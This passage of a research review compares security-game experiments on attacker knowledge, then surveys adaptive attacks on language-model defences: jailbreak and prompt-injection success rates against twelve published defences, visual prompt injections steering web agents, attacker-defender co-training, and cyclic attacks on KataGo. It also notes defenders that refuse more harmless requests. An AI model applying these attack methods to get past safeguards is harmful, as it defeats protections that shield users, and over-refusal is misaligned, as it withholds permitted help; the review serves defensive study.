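Readers can also use a table like this to check whether an experiment worked. In each column, the defender that prepared for that attacker should do at least as well as the other defender, because it could have played the other's strategy. In each row, the better-informed attacker should gain at least as much as the other attacker, because it could have ignored its extra information. If trained players break either rule, their training has not found the best strategies, and the results reflect imperfect training as well as the value of information.

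Testing against several attackers matters even when nobody's information changes. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, simulated ten servers that an attacker probes until it takes them over. The defender can reinstall a server, which removes the attacker but takes the server offline for a while. Two of their simple defenders change places depending on the attacker:

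| Defender's score | Attacker keeps probing the same server | Attacker picks servers at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinstalls the most-probed server | 86.8 | 75.2 |
| Reinstalls a random server | 67.1 | 76.2 |

A defender trained by reinforcement learning scored about 88 against both attackers. But a scripted rule, which reinstalled servers that had been probed many times or had not been probed for a while, scored 93.0 and 89.5.

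### What an attacker gains from seeing the alerts

Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game*, varied only the attacker's information, in a very simple game. At each step, the attacker either infects one more computer or leaves. If it leaves in time, it scores one point for each infected computer. If the defender shuts the network down first, it scores nothing. Each infection triggers an alert with probability p, and a false alarm occurs at each step with probability q. The defender sees only the number of alerts, and shuts down when it reaches

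threshold = ⌈1/p⌉ × (p + q − pq), rounded down,

where ⌈1/p⌉ is 1/p rounded up. This is roughly the number of alerts the defender would expect by the time an attacker has set one off itself.

The study compared three attackers. The full-knowledge attacker knows p, q and the threshold, and sees the number of alerts, so it leaves just in time. The partial-knowledge attacker knows p and q and can work out the threshold, but it can't see the alerts, so it has to decide in advance how long to stay. The zero-knowledge attacker knows none of this. It gets ten attempts and learns from each, and its score is the average over all ten.

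Suppose p is 0.1 and q is 0.2. An alert then occurs with probability 0.28 at each step, and the defender shuts down at the second alert. The full-knowledge attacker infects 2/0.28 computers on average, or about 7.1. By the paper's rule, the partial-knowledge attacker plans to stay for (1 − 0.28)/0.1 = 7.2 steps. If it stays for 7, it gets away 46% of the time and scores 3.25 on average. The rule is an estimate of when the shutdown will come and does not maximise the score, so the attacker could do slightly better by leaving after 5 steps, for an average of 3.43.

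Galinkin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of p and q, with a million trials for each:

| Attacker | Knows the alert rates | Sees the number of alerts | Mean score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full knowledge | Yes | Yes | 9.47 | 113.09 |
| Partial knowledge | Yes | No | 3.82 | 72.07 |
| Zero knowledge | No | No | 2.38 | 16.29 |

Seeing the alerts gained attackers an average of 5.65 points, and knowing the alert rates gained them another 1.45. The defender followed the same rule throughout, so these differences reflect the attackers' information and how well they used it.

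The mean scores mostly reflect networks that detect almost nothing. A fully informed attacker stays for about 1/p steps whatever the false-alarm rate, because more false alarms also raise the threshold. That is about 100 steps at the lowest detection rate in the simulation and about one at the highest. The lowest of the 20 detection rates alone accounts for roughly 60% of the average of 1/p. The zero-knowledge score also depends on the number of attempts, which Galinkin and colleagues set at ten, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

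The threshold rule doesn't account for what the attacker knows. A defender who expected the full-knowledge attacker could shut down earlier, but would then also shut down more often when no attacker was present. The paper suggests that a defender who wrongly assumes the attacker has full knowledge will be too aggressive, but it does not test this.

### The price of pessimism

Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, tested defenders that learn in a game on random networks of 50 computers, or nodes. The attacker starts on one node and wins if it controls more than 80% of the network, as a ransomware gang might want to. The defender wins by removing the attacker or holding out until the game ends. At each step, the defender can make a node slightly harder to attack, make it almost safe, restore it to its original state, scan for intruders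 or do nothing. Restoring a node carries the largest penalty. The defender sees alerts, some of them false.

They trained attackers and defenders together by reinforcement learning, in two settings:

| Setting | What the attacker sees |
| --- | --- |
| Optimistic | The nodes it controls and their neighbours, but not how vulnerable they are |
| Pessimistic | Everything the defender sees |

The names describe the defender's assumption about the attacker. The actions, costs and rewards were the same in both settings. After 3,000 training episodes (a table in the paper lists 3,500), each defender played 500 episodes against each kind of attacker. Each also played against a scripted attacker that neither had faced in training.

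The optimistic defender did better on average. Both defenders did well against the scripted attacker, which Galinkin and colleagues take as a sign that training against learning opponents is better than training against scripted ones. However, they had no defender trained against scripted attackers for comparison.

The two defenders also acted differently:

| Share of the defender's actions | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
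| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore a node | 41.85% | 33.4% |
| Make a node almost safe | 38.83% | 41.33% |
| Make a node slightly harder to attack | 16.1% | 20.68% |
| Scan | 3.22% | 3.19% |
| Do nothing | 0% | 1.4% |

The pessimistic defender spent more of its time on expensive repairs and less on prevention. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker's knowledge leads a defender to overreact to false alarms. They call the resulting loss the price of pessimism.

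In the pessimistic setting, scaling the costs of all the defender's actions up or down did not change the learned behaviour as long as the relative costs stayed the same, so the result is less likely to be due to the general level of costs.

### Caution or failed training?

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the name suggests. In the pessimistic setting, the attacker soon learned to win, and the defender's rewards fell and never recovered. According to Galinkin and colleagues, the defender settled in a local optimum, a strategy that small changes could not improve, though much better strategies may exist. It learned to lose by less rather than to win, possibly because the penalty for losing was smaller when the defender came closer to holding out.

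Pessimistic defenders trained for up to 10,000 episodes did even worse in testing than the one trained for 3,000. If the poor results were only a drawback of a good strategy against a well-informed attacker, longer training should have brought the defender closer to that strategy.

The cross-test supports the same conclusion. Galinkin and colleagues say that the optimistic defender did significantly better on average "across all settings". If this includes the games against the full-knowledge attacker, the optimistic defender did better than the pessimistic one even against the attacker the pessimistic one had trained with. That could not happen at an equilibrium of the pessimistic game, because both defenders see the same things and have the same actions, so the pessimistic one could have played the optimistic one's strategy.

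In the two-target game, preparing for the less informed attacker also hurt the defender when the attacker turned out to see the guard. That didn't happen here, which is another reason to suspect a problem with the training. The 500 test episodes can't confirm or rule this out, because they measure how much a trained defender's score varies between games, not how much a second training run would have changed it. A better check would be to start training the pessimistic defender from what the optimistic one had learned and see whether it still ended up worse.

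The result is still useful for training such a defender. A beginner may learn very little from an opponent who wins almost every game, so a defender may need to start against a weaker one. But this is about training, and the best finished strategy may still be a cautious one.

Galinkin and colleagues also tried an attacker who has to act without knowing how the defender will respond. It chooses its next action from a weighted average of three probability distributions:

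γ × usual + (1 − γ) × [ (1 − μ) × best case + μ × worst case ].

The attacker learned the best-case distribution against a defender who does nothing, and the worst-case one against a defender who sees everything. μ is the attacker's estimate of how strongly the defender suspects an intruder, and γ is its confidence in its usual behaviour, which falls whenever it notices the defender acting. Suppose the probability of launching a basic attack is 0.6 under its usual behaviour, 0.8 in the best case and 0.2 in the worst case. With γ at 0.5 and μ at 0.4, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.58.

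This rule made little difference against the optimistic defender. Against the pessimistic one, it somewhat lowered the zero-knowledge attacker's rewards, but the defender also did significantly worse. This is possible because the game isn't zero-sum, and a long contest with many actions that carry large penalties can lower both players' rewards.

### When the attacker's knowledge doesn't matter

Learning adds so much noise that it helps to look at a study without it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* computes where a defender should place a limited number of detectors in a network. The attacker is already inside, at a place the defender doesn't know, and moves towards a valuable machine until the defender returns. A route of ℓ steps without a detector succeeds with probability

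(attacker's speed / (attacker's speed + defender's speed))^ℓ.

If the attacker averages two moves between the defender's visits, this is (2/3)^ℓ for ℓ steps, or 44.4% for two steps and 13.2% for five. The study compares attackers who see the detectors, attackers who hold beliefs about where they are, and attackers who know nothing about them and consider every placement equally likely.

One of its examples has two short routes, through B and C, that each succeed with probability 0.80, and a long one that succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector, which never misses. An attacker who can see it takes an unguarded short route and succeeds with probability 0.80, wherever the detector is. For an attacker who considers all four possible positions equally likely, the study gives 0.60, which is the average over those positions and so applies to a defender who places the detector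 at random. A sensible defender would do better, since a detector at B reduces the success probability to 0.40 if the attacker picks one of the short routes at random.

The defender could toss a coin between B and C and achieve the same 0.40 against an attacker who knows its probabilities. The study allows only fixed placements, on the grounds that companies find random ones hard to carry out. The difference between 0.80 and 0.40 is therefore the defender's loss from letting the attacker see the detector itself, as with the visible guard.

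The study also proves that a defender who knows how the attackers' beliefs are distributed does at least as well, on average, by preparing for those beliefs as by preparing for an attacker who sees everything. Excessive pessimism can therefore worsen the defender's results even if the defender makes no mistakes in training. This follows because a placement that is optimal against one group of attackers must do at least as well against that group as any other placement. The proof's weak point is the assumption that the defender knows the distribution. In the model, the defender knows it because the defender plants the misleading clues.

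How much the attacker's knowledge matters depends on the network. The attack graph of MiR100, an industrial robot, has 16 nodes and 24 connections, and most routes pass through a few bottlenecks. The defender's best placements were the same for all three attackers. The graph of Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable demonstration website, has 33 nodes and 57 connections, with four largely separate ways in. The best placements differed between attackers in this graph, and the defender did worse when it used the placement for an all-seeing attacker against attackers with mistaken beliefs.

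In both networks, ignoring strategy altogether cost a great deal. With five detectors, the attacker's success was:

| Network | Optimised placement | Detectors on the shortest routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiR100 | 2.5% | 16.7% |
| Unguard | 9% | 27.5% |

A defender whose network has clear bottlenecks can therefore guard them without first working out what the attacker knows. These calculations assume that the detectors are perfect and that the defender gets no alerts between placements.

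### Attackers with new moves

A defender can also be wrong about what the attacker is able to do, especially if it has trained only on old attacks.

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) studies this on CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated company network that researchers use to compare automated defenders. The attacker starts on an office computer and tries to disrupt a server that runs a critical service. The challenge comes with two scripted attackers, and both defenders in the study, CardiffUni and KEEP, stopped them completely.

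They then let the attacker flood machines with traffic and break into them with a method that the defender notices 10% of the time instead of 95%. Flooding is a new action, while the quieter break-in mainly changes what the defender observes. Nobody knew how best to use these abilities, so they trained new attackers by reinforcement learning against each defender. The table shows the share of time steps in which these attackers disrupted the critical service. In the last column, KEEP had trained further against the new attacker and the two scripted ones.

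| Attacker's abilities | CardiffUni | KEEP | KEEP after more training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 61% | 43% | 0% |
| With quieter break-ins | 72% | 71% | 8% |
| With both | 67% | 63% | 0% |

KEEP showed the effect Potteiger and colleagues were looking for. It held out against a learning attacker with the original abilities but failed when the attacker gained new ones. CardiffUni, which had won the original competition, failed even against a learning attacker with the original abilities, because it had prepared only for scripted opponents.

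The attackers were not playing perfectly either. Attackers that could both flood machines and break in quietly could have ignored the flooding and done at least as well as those that could only break in quietly. Instead, their success against KEEP was 63%, compared with 71%, probably because the training rewarded them for flooding at least three machines before moving on. The choice of training rewards had a large effect. With the challenge's original rewards, success against KEEP was only 14% for attackers that could break in quietly and 15% for those that could also flood machines, so testing with these attackers would have made KEEP look fairly safe.

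The extra training cost KEEP little against the old opponents. Its average reward against the scripted attackers fell from −14.9 and −16.8 to between −17.8 and −24.9, depending on the attacker and the scenario. For comparison, it had received −757.5 against the attacker with quieter break-ins before the extra training and −55.2 afterwards. But the attacker stopped learning while KEEP adapted to it. The last column therefore shows that KEEP learned to beat a known attack, and leaves open how it would do if the attacker trained again. (Tests of language-model defences face the same problem.)

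### Telling real attackers about decoys

People may not use information in the way these models assume. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the largest experiment on this with professionals. More than 130 red teamers, whose job is to attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses, spent two days trying to break into a simulated company network.

The study varied two things. Some participants had a network with 50 real machines, and others had the same network with 50 decoys added. The decoys answered scans almost exactly like real machines, but nobody could break into them. Separately, some participants read that there might be deception on the network, and others did not. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed 123 of them:

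| | Not told about deception | Told about deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No decoys | 35 | 28 |
| Decoys | 30 | 30 |

(One passage of the 2021 paper says that the participants with decoys received the warning. This must be a slip, as there would then be no uninformed group with decoys.)

Only the comparison between columns isolates the effect of information, because adding decoys changes the network. The warning was true for participants whose network had decoys and misleading for the others.

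Earlier researchers disagreed about how warning attackers about deception would affect them. According to Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, one survey had found deception much more effective when attackers don't know about it. Others had argued that attackers who know about deception start to suspect it everywhere and mistake harmless faults for traps.

A small calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose an attack works on 60% of real machines and never on a decoy. An attacker who thinks that half the machines are decoys tries one and fails. By Bayes' rule, it should now believe that the machine is a decoy with probability

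0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.71.

An attacker who had put the chance of a decoy at only 5% would raise that estimate to 12% and probably keep trying. The warning saves attackers time on decoys but also makes them give up on real machines too soon. On a network without decoys, the warning can only make them give up too soon.

The main finding of Ferguson-Walter and colleagues' 2021 analysis is that decoys together with the warning affected attackers' behaviour most, compared with the group that had neither. They judged this by several measures of how far the participants got. So a defender who has decoys may benefit from telling attackers about them.

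Participants who faced decoys without being warned about them interacted with the decoys most. According to statistics from Ferguson-Walter's thesis, quoted in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), the number of decoy alerts differed between conditions (F(6, 246) = 9.08, p < .001), and this group made significantly more scans, probes and single contacts with decoys. Whether to disclose the decoys therefore depends on the defender's goal. Secrecy draws attackers to the decoys, which helps a defender who uses them as an alarm, while disclosure seems to do more to slow attackers down.

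*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) also found that participants who believed deception was present were more likely to report confusion and self-doubt, and became frustrated more often. This is weaker evidence about the warning's effects than comparing the warned and unwarned groups would be, because the experimenters could assign the warning at random but not the belief. People who are struggling may also be quicker to suspect a trick.

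On the second day, the researchers changed the conditions to see whether the effects lasted. Participants who had been warned on the first day received no new warning, those with decoys lost them, and those with neither got decoys without being told. This tests whether participants keep a belief about the defender after the facts behind it change, which one-round models can't show.

The study has some limitations. Where possible, the researchers put everyone in a session into the same condition, so differences between sessions may look like effects of the decoys or the warning. All participants knew beforehand that the exercise would measure how well defensive software worked, so even the uninformed ones had a reason to be suspicious. Red teamers in a supervised two-day exercise also risk nothing by attacking a decoy, whereas a criminal might be discovered.

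### The experiments side by side

The table compares the experiments by what each side knows, what it observes and who adapts.

| Experiment | Knowledge | Observation | Adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eghtesad and colleagues, ten servers | Both sides know the rules; the cross-test varies only their strategies | The attacker sees which servers it controls; the defender sees probes | Learned players train against each other's latest strategies; scripted ones follow fixed rules |
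| Galinkin and colleagues, noisy game | The attacker knows the alert rates, or doesn't | The defender sees the alerts; the attacker sees them only with full knowledge | The zero-knowledge attacker learns over ten attempts; the defender's rule is fixed |
| Galinkin and colleagues, price of pessimism | Each side learns about the other only through training | The attacker sees its surroundings, or everything the defender sees | Both sides learn in training and stop before the tests |
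| *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense* | The attacker knows the placement, has beliefs about it or knows nothing | The defender gets no alerts | The attacker plans its route around what it knows or believes |
| Potteiger and colleagues, new abilities | The defender has trained without the new abilities | The defender notices 10% of quiet break-ins, against 95% of ordinary ones | The attacker trains against a fixed defender, then KEEP against a fixed attacker |
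| Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, red teamers | Participants read a warning about deception, or don't | Decoys look like real machines in scans | Participants can change tactics as they go; the decoys don't react |

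## What happens when AI defences are tested against attackers who adapt to them?

Potteiger and colleagues ended their experiment once KEEP had learned to beat a new attacker, so the defender had the last move. Many tests of language-model defences end the same way. Researchers collect attacks that worked on earlier models, design a defence, and report how many of the old attacks still succeed. In practice, a company usually releases a defence first, and attackers then look for something that gets past it.

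Suppose every recorded attack in the two-target game hit A. A defender who always guards A would have stopped all of them, so a test on these records would give an attack success rate of 0%. But an attacker who sees that A is guarded would hit B and succeed every time.

Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker moves second. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, as long as the key remains secret. *Kerckhoffs's principle* extends this to defences in general, so the defender should assume that the attacker knows the design. The defender may still keep a key or a random draw secret, like the day's guard position in the games of commitment, because replacing a leaked key is much easier than replacing the design. Defence-specific attacks, which machine-learning papers call "adaptive attacks", apply this principle.

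Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model a conversation with a language model as a game. At each turn, the defender commits to a reply, and the attacker sees it before writing the next message. If the model eventually produces harmful content, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. Otherwise both get 0. There are too many possible messages to solve this game, so Han and Zhu use a local condition, under which the defence is stable if the current message fails and similar messages succeed, on average, no more than a small share of the time. This is a weak guarantee, because an attacker needs only one success. If 1% of similar messages work, an attacker who tries 100 at random has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through. The payoffs also include no penalty for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused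 everything would be optimal.

*Position* (2025), a paper on defences with mathematical guarantees, describes how image classifiers defended only against known attacks were beaten by new ones. The early attacks changed an image in a single step, and researchers responded by training classifiers on images changed this way. Attackers then used several steps. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's outputs, countered those attacks until researchers broke it too. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defences did better when they optimised a new attack at every step of training, as in Vorobeychik's formula. Even these helped only against the kinds of change they had trained on.

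### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that research on language models has overlooked this lesson. They attacked 12 published defences. Some are meant to prevent *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to break its rules. Others are meant to prevent *prompt injections*, in which someone places instructions in text that the model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email.

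| How the defence works | Defences | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Uses a separate model to screen text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
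| Runs a hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; every Data Sentinel test failed |

Most of the papers that introduced the defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching when they used static attacks.

They define three levels of access: white-box, black-box with scores, and black-box with only the text that the model produces. At every level, they assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. Their attacks all follow the same loop, which proposes an input, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and revises them. The four families of attack differ in who or what does the proposing:

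- Gradient methods need white-box access. Nasr and colleagues consider them still unreliable for language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, which had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- Search uses one language model to rewrite promising attempts and another to rate the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers write their own attempts. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

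For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack methods they thought most likely to succeed, so no defence faced all four. That choice makes sense for showing that a defence can fail.

The success rates for the search and the competition are not directly comparable. The search succeeds in a case if any of its attempts works, whereas the competition results give the share of individual submissions that worked. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% or 0.3% of human submissions succeeded, depending on how long the model was set to reason, but that was enough to beat the challenge.

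### What the jump from 1% to 95% includes

The attacks in the new tests knew more than static ones, but they also received feedback and used far more computation. The results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars, help to show how much this matters. They include a model without any defence:

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
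| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, search raised the success rate from 30% to 100% with no defence in place. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so even a useless defence would have appeared to give perfect protection against it. The 1% for Spotlighting has a similar explanation. It comes from MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, on which the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting.

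A defence's contribution is the difference between the attack search's success rate with and without it. PIGuard lowered that rate by 29 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues say that the prompt-based defences offered no improvement over an undefended model. That matches the results on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate from 75% to 47%. It is unclear how much of that drop Spotlighting caused, because they ran only one search per case and results varied a lot between searches.

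The best evidence on the value of knowing a defence comes from MELON. It runs the model twice, first with the user's request and then with a request merely to summarise what the tools returned. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON concludes that the instruction came from the tool output. On Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Static | 23% |
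| Search, without knowing the defence | 76% |
| Search, with full knowledge of the defence | 95% |

Knowing the design added 19 points. Switching from the static attack to the search added 53, but that gain reflects both feedback and computation.

Keeping a key secret isn't enough if an attack can succeed without it. The Data Sentinel defence asks a detector to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of tampering. Nasr and colleagues' attack changed the model's task while the detector still repeated the key. However, they scored their attempts using the probability that the detector assigned to the key, which an outsider probably couldn't see.

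The people in the competition didn't know that there might be a defence, but they got feedback by watching the model's reasoning and actions as it responded. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares one search with up to several hundred people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

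The competition's success rates per submission are a poor measure of the defences. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. PromptGuard only screens inputs, so it could hardly have made the model easier to fool. The higher rate seems more likely to come from differences in who took part, or from practice on other challenges.

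Readers can't use the scores in the first table to rank the defences either, because the benchmarks, models and criteria for success differed. An attack on StruQ, for example, succeeded if the model printed a particular phrase. The study also left out defences that plan the model's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that re-optimises its attacks for each defence, found the strongest protection in CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where each tool's inputs may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Nasr and colleagues caution that planning ahead suits only some tasks and makes a system less useful.

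### Fixed, defence-specific and transferred attacks

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, studied web agents, which are models that browse websites for a user. Each test page showed a pop-up that looked like an ordinary notice but led the agent to a harmful action, such as downloading a file. The experiment compared three kinds of attacker:

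| Attacker | Knowledge of the defence | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | None | None |
| Defence-specific | Its inputs, instructions and decision rules, but not its parameters | From the defended agent, for up to 10 rounds |
| Transferred | The same | Only from a different agent with the same defence |

One agent saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the buttons and fields on the page. For each agent and defence, Zhang and colleagues used 180 pages and ran each one three times. They chose the final version of each defence-specific attack before testing it in new runs, so a lucky attempt during the search didn't count.

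| Defence | Browser agent: fixed | Browser agent: defence-specific | Screenshot agent: fixed | Screenshot agent: defence-specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares actions with the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
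| ICD, which shows the agent examples of caution | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Adapting the attack raised its average success rate across all the defences tested from 81% to 92% against the browser agent and from 78% to 92% against the screenshot agent. The increases were much larger against the defences that had worked against the fixed attack, but the averages rose less because most of the defences had already failed.

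The clearest case is SnapGuard, where most of the increase in successful attacks must have come from getting past the detector, because the fixed pages already succeeded about nine times in ten against an undefended agent. The attacker both knew how the detector worked and saw its reports, so the experiment doesn't show how much each helped. SnapGuard's initial success was also partly accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity that the plain borders in the browser screenshots often triggered.

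Attacks optimised against one agent also worked against others. Zhang and colleagues reused selected attack pages against two other models without querying those models or optimising the pages further. Success averaged 84.1% and 94.7% on the two models for browser agents, and 92.2% and 83.9% for screenshot agents. On the original model, the same pages had success rates of 96.6% for browser agents and 98.3% for screenshot agents. An attacker who knows the defence may therefore not need access to the target agent. These tests moved attacks between agents with the same defence, so they don't show whether an attack designed for one defence also works against another.

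Finally, they trained WARD-2B on their attack pages. Attack success fell to 0% on both agents, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser agent and to 38.9% for the screenshot agent. The success rates before retraining are the same as for the fixed attack, so they apparently didn't optimise new attacks against the retrained detector, and the defender again had the last move. The obvious response to such a detector, which *AutoDojo* describes, is to run the attack loop again.

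### Training attackers and defenders together

A defender could try to run this loop itself before release. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained attacking models by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. The table shows how their 14-billion-parameter attacker performed on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that the attacker had not trained on.

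| | One message | Up to five messages, each written after seeing the last reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| After training | 79.5% | 91.0% |

Both training and longer conversations helped the attacker, but five messages give it more chances as well as more feedback, so the gain from longer conversations may not come from feedback alone. The trained attacker also succeeded 82.0% to 88.5% of the time against three models it had not encountered before.

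Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with SEMA, an attacker that writes all its messages before seeing any replies. SEMA did worse on HarmBench against all four models, by 6.5 to 10.5 points, but did better against three of the four on requests similar to those in training. The researchers think that feedback helps an attacker deal with unfamiliar requests. This is plausible, but the two attackers were also trained by different methods.

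Bullwinkel and colleagues then trained both sides, updating the attacker and defender in turn. They rewarded the defender for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The defender was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns give attack success rates on sets of prompts the defender had not trained on.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
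| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| Trained with a 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Trained with a 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

Training against the larger attacker made the defender more robust, but the defender also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Training also went better when the attacker had practised beforehand. An unpractised attacker almost always lost, so the defender learned little. This was the opposite of what happened to the pessimistic defender in Galinkin and colleagues' experiment.

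As the attacker improved, it settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is why the defender improved least on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in a different style. The prompts in the table are all fixed, so the table doesn't show how the defender would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) comes closer to such a test by running published attack methods against a jointly trained defender. Two methods that write readable messages succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against its version of Qwen, down from 45.0% and 48.8% before training. A gradient-based method, GCG, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. The defence was mainly designed for readable messages, and it protected best against those.

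Longer training may help, but it is hard to know when to stop. *CHASE* (2026) ran three cycles of training an attacker and then a defender. On five attack methods kept out of training, the average harmfulness score of the responses fell from 0.272 after the first cycle to 0.162 after the second and 0.115 after the third. The paper interprets the shrinking improvements as a sign that the two sides are converging. Three cycles are few for this conclusion, and progress may also slow because the attacker has stopped finding new kinds of attack.

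OpenAI has tried the approach on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a varied group of defenders so that it would learn to look for each one's weaknesses. The attacker can alter one document or tool response in the defender's task and send the defender a limited number of test queries. It earns a reward if its attack works and follows the rules, while the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.

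According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, it succeeded more often than human attackers. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company calls its most robust model so far against prompt injections. OpenAI ran these tests on its own systems, and they are better evidence of GPT-Red's strength than of how well GPT-5.6 would resist a new attacker.

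### Nine rounds of repair in Go

In the board game Go, a defender can keep improving against every attack it has seen and still lose to the next one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training an attacker that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The attacker played Go poorly but won by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, a method called the *cyclic attack*. The paper also reports that one of its authors learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

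Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several repairs to KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In every test, the attacker could query KataGo's network with any position but could not see its parameters. KataGo's developers had already added cyclic positions to its training, after which it never lost to the original attacker. After further training against the repaired program, which took only 8% of the computation used for the defence, the attacker won 92% of games. The developers then added positions from newer attacks, but another version of the cyclic attack beat the updated program in 56% of games, even when the program searched very deeply before each move.

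Tseng and colleagues next trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and played every defender against every attacker. With enough search, each defender usually beat the attackers from earlier rounds, and each attacker usually beat earlier defenders. But the ninth attacker, which was trained against the final defender, still won 42% of games against it when the defender searched very deeply.

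They also trained a new attacker that had not taken part in any of the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender. It won 81% of games when the defender searched to a moderate depth, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as deeply. The training had therefore made the defender harder to beat, but much of the protection depended on letting it search more deeply.

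Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer didn't solve the problem either. A retrained attacker beat the new program in 78% of games.

Most of these attacks were variations on the same idea, and people can easily learn to defend against them. The defenders learned particular examples but not the general rule. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them. About 95% of the computation in the nine rounds therefore went into finding attacks, while an outside attacker needs to find only one that the defender missed.

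Go programs should be easier to defend than language models, since the rules of Go are fixed and a Go program doesn't have to serve ordinary users while resisting attacks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks. They also suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attacks, which is close to what OpenAI later did with GPT-Red.

### Separating knowledge, feedback and computation

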